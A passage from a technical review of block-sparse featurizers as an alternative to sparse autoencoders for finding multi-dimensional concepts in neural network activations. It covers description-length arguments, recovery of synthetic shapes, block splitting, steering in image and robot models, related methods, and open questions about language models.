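so the only penalty is for switching a block on, and every position inside it is equally cheap. This assumption also shows the method's main limitation. A circle is only the rim of a two-dimensional ball, and nothing in the training looks for that rim. A BSF can find the plane that contains the weekdays, but someone still has to find the curve within it.

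### The cost of naming what is active

A larger block always reconstructs at least as well as a smaller one, so reconstruction alone can't determine the best size. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to send an activation vector to within an agreed error. The total includes the bits for identifying the active blocks, giving their codes and correcting the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary.

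The number of bits needed to specify which k of G blocks are active is log₂ of the number of ways to choose them. For 10 blocks out of 1,000, this is about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 30 active features out of 3,000, and specifying them takes about 239 bits. The extra 161 bits allow for any combination of 30 features, which is unnecessary if the features always fire in the same groups of three. But if the ten active concepts were straight directions, the SAE would need only ten active features, and specifying them would take about 94 bits, only 16 more than the blocks.

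In DINOv3, a widely used image model, the Grassmannian BSF had the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions when the agreed error was 20% of the variance. Fel and colleagues chose that level because similar errors barely affected image classification. The best block size for the Vanilla BSF was between one and three dimensions, and with one-dimensional blocks it is an SAE whose activations can be negative. So the advantage of blocks depends partly on the version of BSF. Fel and colleagues also warn that description lengths differ little near the best block size.

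The published comparison doesn't directly test how many bits blocks save in naming what is active. Each curve varies the block size but fixes the number of blocks and the number active, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every point. Larger blocks must therefore do better on these curves by leaving a smaller error to correct. The SAE at one end of each curve also has fewer directions in total. A closer match to the 78-bit example would compare a BSF with an SAE that has the same total number of directions and the same number active.

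### Recovery of known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial data similar to the data in the earlier SAE experiments. The data contained 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes, and each data point was the sum of points from four concepts. For each concept, they found the block whose firing best predicted the concept's presence and measured how much of the concept's variance that block reconstructed. For the SAE, they used as many of its best-fitting features as the concept had dimensions.

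The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 that a method given the true spaces could reach. The SAE scored 0.53. An SAE that recovered every straight segment perfectly would score about 0.5, so this one either recovered almost nothing of the curved shapes or also failed to fully recover some of the segments.

The setup of this test strongly favours BSFs, because the data follow exactly the model that Fel and colleagues derived BSFs from, and each method used the best settings from a sweep. The test shows that training can find the right blocks when they exist, which the theorem about SAEs and compact capture did not show, but it doesn't establish that a language model's activations have this structure.

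In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram examined the Grassmannian version on nearly the same artificial data. They also grouped the SAE's features after training, using two methods based on firing statistics, to see whether this improved its results. In one version of the data the concepts occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
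|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping closes about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the BSF when concepts are independent, and at most 56% when they are correlated. Grouping methods can mistake two concepts that often occur together for one. Partial correlation is less prone to this because, like the Ising model, it accounts for the other features. Concepts in real text are certainly correlated, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide.

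Both methods scored lower here than in Fel and colleagues' test. The SAE's score may be lower because Jerpelea and Ananthram seem to have matched each concept to a single feature when they didn't group features. For the BSF, they used three-dimensional blocks throughout instead of choosing the best size from a sweep. But a drop this large, from at least 0.93 to 0.77, suggests that good results depend on careful tuning.

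### Blocks split and merge too

The BSF's lower score came mostly from concepts that were split between blocks. Across ten training runs, a single block almost always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori. Circles, disks and Swiss rolls sometimes took two blocks, and sometimes even eight weren't enough. But every concept fitted into one block in at least one run.

These splits differ from the tiling in SAEs because the two blocks cover different axes of a shape, rather than different regions. One block might hold a Swiss roll's length and the other part of its spiral. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to learn the same concept at about the same time, overlapped for a while, and then moved apart until their spaces were almost at right angles. By then each block held something the other lacked, so nothing in training favored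 merging them.

Changing the total number of blocks didn't help, even when it matched the number of concepts. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. Each data point contained four concepts, and when the BSF could use eight blocks per data point, every concept split. On real activations, the right number of active blocks is therefore as hard to choose as an SAE's sparsity budget.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks become very similar, the one that has won more of these comparisons keeps the concept permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

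Blocks can also be too large. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated straight concepts sharing one three-dimensional block. They tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but the three-dimensional blocks had longer codes and were selected too often. When they corrected for size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. The right assignment would have given a lower loss, but concepts settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

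The splitting also happens with real data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images and text, most features were spread over several blocks. They had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

### What blocks reveal in image models

Fel and colleagues report that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions, even when a block has room for 16. They measure this with the stable rank, which is roughly a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. Their appendix reports the effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions. For 16-dimensional blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, it is about 60 to 66% of the maximum, or roughly ten dimensions. The two-to-four figure therefore reasonably describes the strongest variation in a block, but it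 leaves out weaker dimensions that the block also uses.

The clearest example of a recovered shape comes from the image model InceptionV1. Its neurons and SAE features each cover a narrow range of curve angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that stays active at every angle and reconstructs the whole range.

As a curve in the image turns through a full circle, the block's contribution follows a combination of waves. The wave that completes one cycle accounts for 59% of the variance, and those that complete two and three cycles account for 18% and 12%. The two-cycle wave has the same value after half a turn, which would explain why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for cyclic concepts, although the theory concerns word statistics in text, not images.

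To check that the BSF wasn't producing the faster waves, Fel and colleagues fed the same block an artificial input with only the slowest wave plus noise. The two faster waves then accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance each. In InceptionV1's raw response to real inputs, the faster waves were even stronger than in the block. Both results indicate that the waves come from InceptionV1. Stable rank can understate how many dimensions such a block uses. The three waves need six, but the block's stable rank is only about 3.4 if each wave is spread evenly over its two axes.

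The network's own neurons also divide up the angles, so Fel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the many separate curve features are an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The block shows that these narrow detectors share one connected space, which isn't visible when looking at neurons or SAE features one at a time. It doesn't show that later layers use the space as a whole.

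For DINOv3, they rendered twelve three-dimensional models with the sun in different positions and found one block that follows the amount of light on an object and another that follows the amount of shadow. Both worked for every object. They say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they don't report comparing the blocks with an SAE on this test. The length of the first block's code tracked the amount of light, and length is a single number, so an SAE feature could in principle have tracked it too.

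### Steering inside a block

For steering, Fel and colleagues trained a BSF on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model. They asked SDXL for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen point during four steps of image generation. Different points gave pretzels with different twists and knots. For other concepts, they fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the curved cloud of activations in a block and generated an image at each grid point. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that hats varied smoothly in brim angle and crown shape, and cups of coffee in milk pattern and spoon position.

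These pictures show that a block contains many variations on one concept. But they are selected examples, with no score and no comparison with SAE steering like the one in AxBench. The grid's axes also have no clear meaning, so a user can explore the hats but can't change only the brim angle.

In a larger comparison, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trained BSFs and SAEs on the same activations from models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers told a robot to pick up one of two objects, then changed a few features to make it reach for the other. They chose the features on one set of scenes and tested them on 52 new comparisons. The scores measure the effect of changing these features as a share of the effect of replacing the activations outright.

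| Where they steered | Blocks changed | Directions in those blocks | SAE features changed | BSF score | SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 6.45 | 3.50 | 84% | 82% |
| Image of the scene | 20.4 | 61.2 | 36.3 | 85% | 97% |
| Token used to choose the action | 1 | 3 | 1 | 99.7% | 98% |

The BSF needed fewer units for the noun and the image, but each block had three directions, so it changed more directions than the SAE in every row. The SAE also worked better on the image. Blocks may still be more convenient because a person has fewer units to inspect. The results don't suggest that SAE steering fails for lack of blocks, but the task required switching between two objects, not following a curve.

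### Other units with more than one dimension

Several other methods also replace single directions with larger units, but they make different assumptions about how concepts combine. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers, an older statistical model. It divides the activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which vectors near that centre tend to vary. An activation vector is

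h = centre of its region + movement along the region's directions + noise

They trained versions with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered a whole subject, such as films. To steer, they moved the activation vector part of the way towards a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α × centre

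With α between 0 and 1, this method can't overshoot the centre, unlike adding a large multiple of an SAE direction. In most settings it steered better than SAE features, often scoring about twice as high.

The mixture's weakness is its assumption that each vector comes from one region, so a text about a cold Tuesday would need a region for cold Tuesdays. If a vector could belong to either of two regions, the mixture gives a weighted average of them, not a sum. On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, where every vector is a sum, the mixture scored only 0.38. Treating the same learned directions as blocks that can be added together raised the score to 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues found that the mixture explained only about 55% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 84% for their main SAEs.

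A concept can also be split across regions. Shafran and colleagues found that emotions, for example, were spread over several neighbouring regions. This is another form of tiling, although each tile is larger and has its own internal directions.

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models, is closer to a BSF. It sends an activation vector to a set of small networks called experts, each of which compresses it to a code of a few numbers, and keeps the experts whose codes have the largest magnitude. Several experts can be active at once, so it can represent sums. But it applies a version of the ReLU before the compression, and it selects experts across a batch of vectors. Fel and colleagues measured a score of 0.71 on the artificial data, and 0.85 after they removed the ReLU-like step and selected experts separately for each vector.

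*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) proposes autoencoders with quadratic units, which multiply readings of the activation vector together instead of only adding them up. If x and y are the two coordinates of the weekday circle, then x² + y² is 1 for every day, so one unit can detect all the weekdays, which no weighted sum of x and y can do.

That unit gives the same value for all seven days, though, so identifying the day requires other units or the activation vector itself. A purely quadratic unit also gives the same value for h and −h, so it can't distinguish opposite points on the circle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports that combinations of quadratic units capture multi-dimensional shapes well and reduce reconstruction error in language models. Autoencoders with different assumptions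 about geometry also found the same subspace despite learning different dictionaries, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for the unstable features of SAEs. Bilinear autoencoders weren't included in Fel and colleagues' comparison, so they have no score to compare with those of the other methods.

### How much of this applies to language models

The shattering claim is mainly about language models, but the published tests of BSFs seem to cover only image models and robot models. The closest to a test on text involves the noun in a robot's instruction. Other methods have been applied to language models, including Shafran and colleagues' mixture, SMixAE, bilinear autoencoders, and a method by Dalili and Mahdavi that treats concepts as subspaces. These results support the general idea of using larger units, but they don't show that selecting blocks by length would keep a language model's concepts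 whole.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would work poorly for language if applied directly. A BSF still treats each token separately, as an ordinary SAE does. Block size could also be a problem. Three dimensions are enough for many visual concepts, but the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs about six, so a three-dimensional block would have to split it. A six-dimensional block could hold the curve but might also combine several simpler concepts, as the three-dimensional blocks combined straight ones.

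A direct test would be to train a BSF on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Bhalla and colleagues found dilution, and measure how many blocks it needs to represent weekdays, years and colors. A fair comparison would give an SAE the same number of directions and group its features after training, since grouping recovered much of the BSF's advantage on artificial data.
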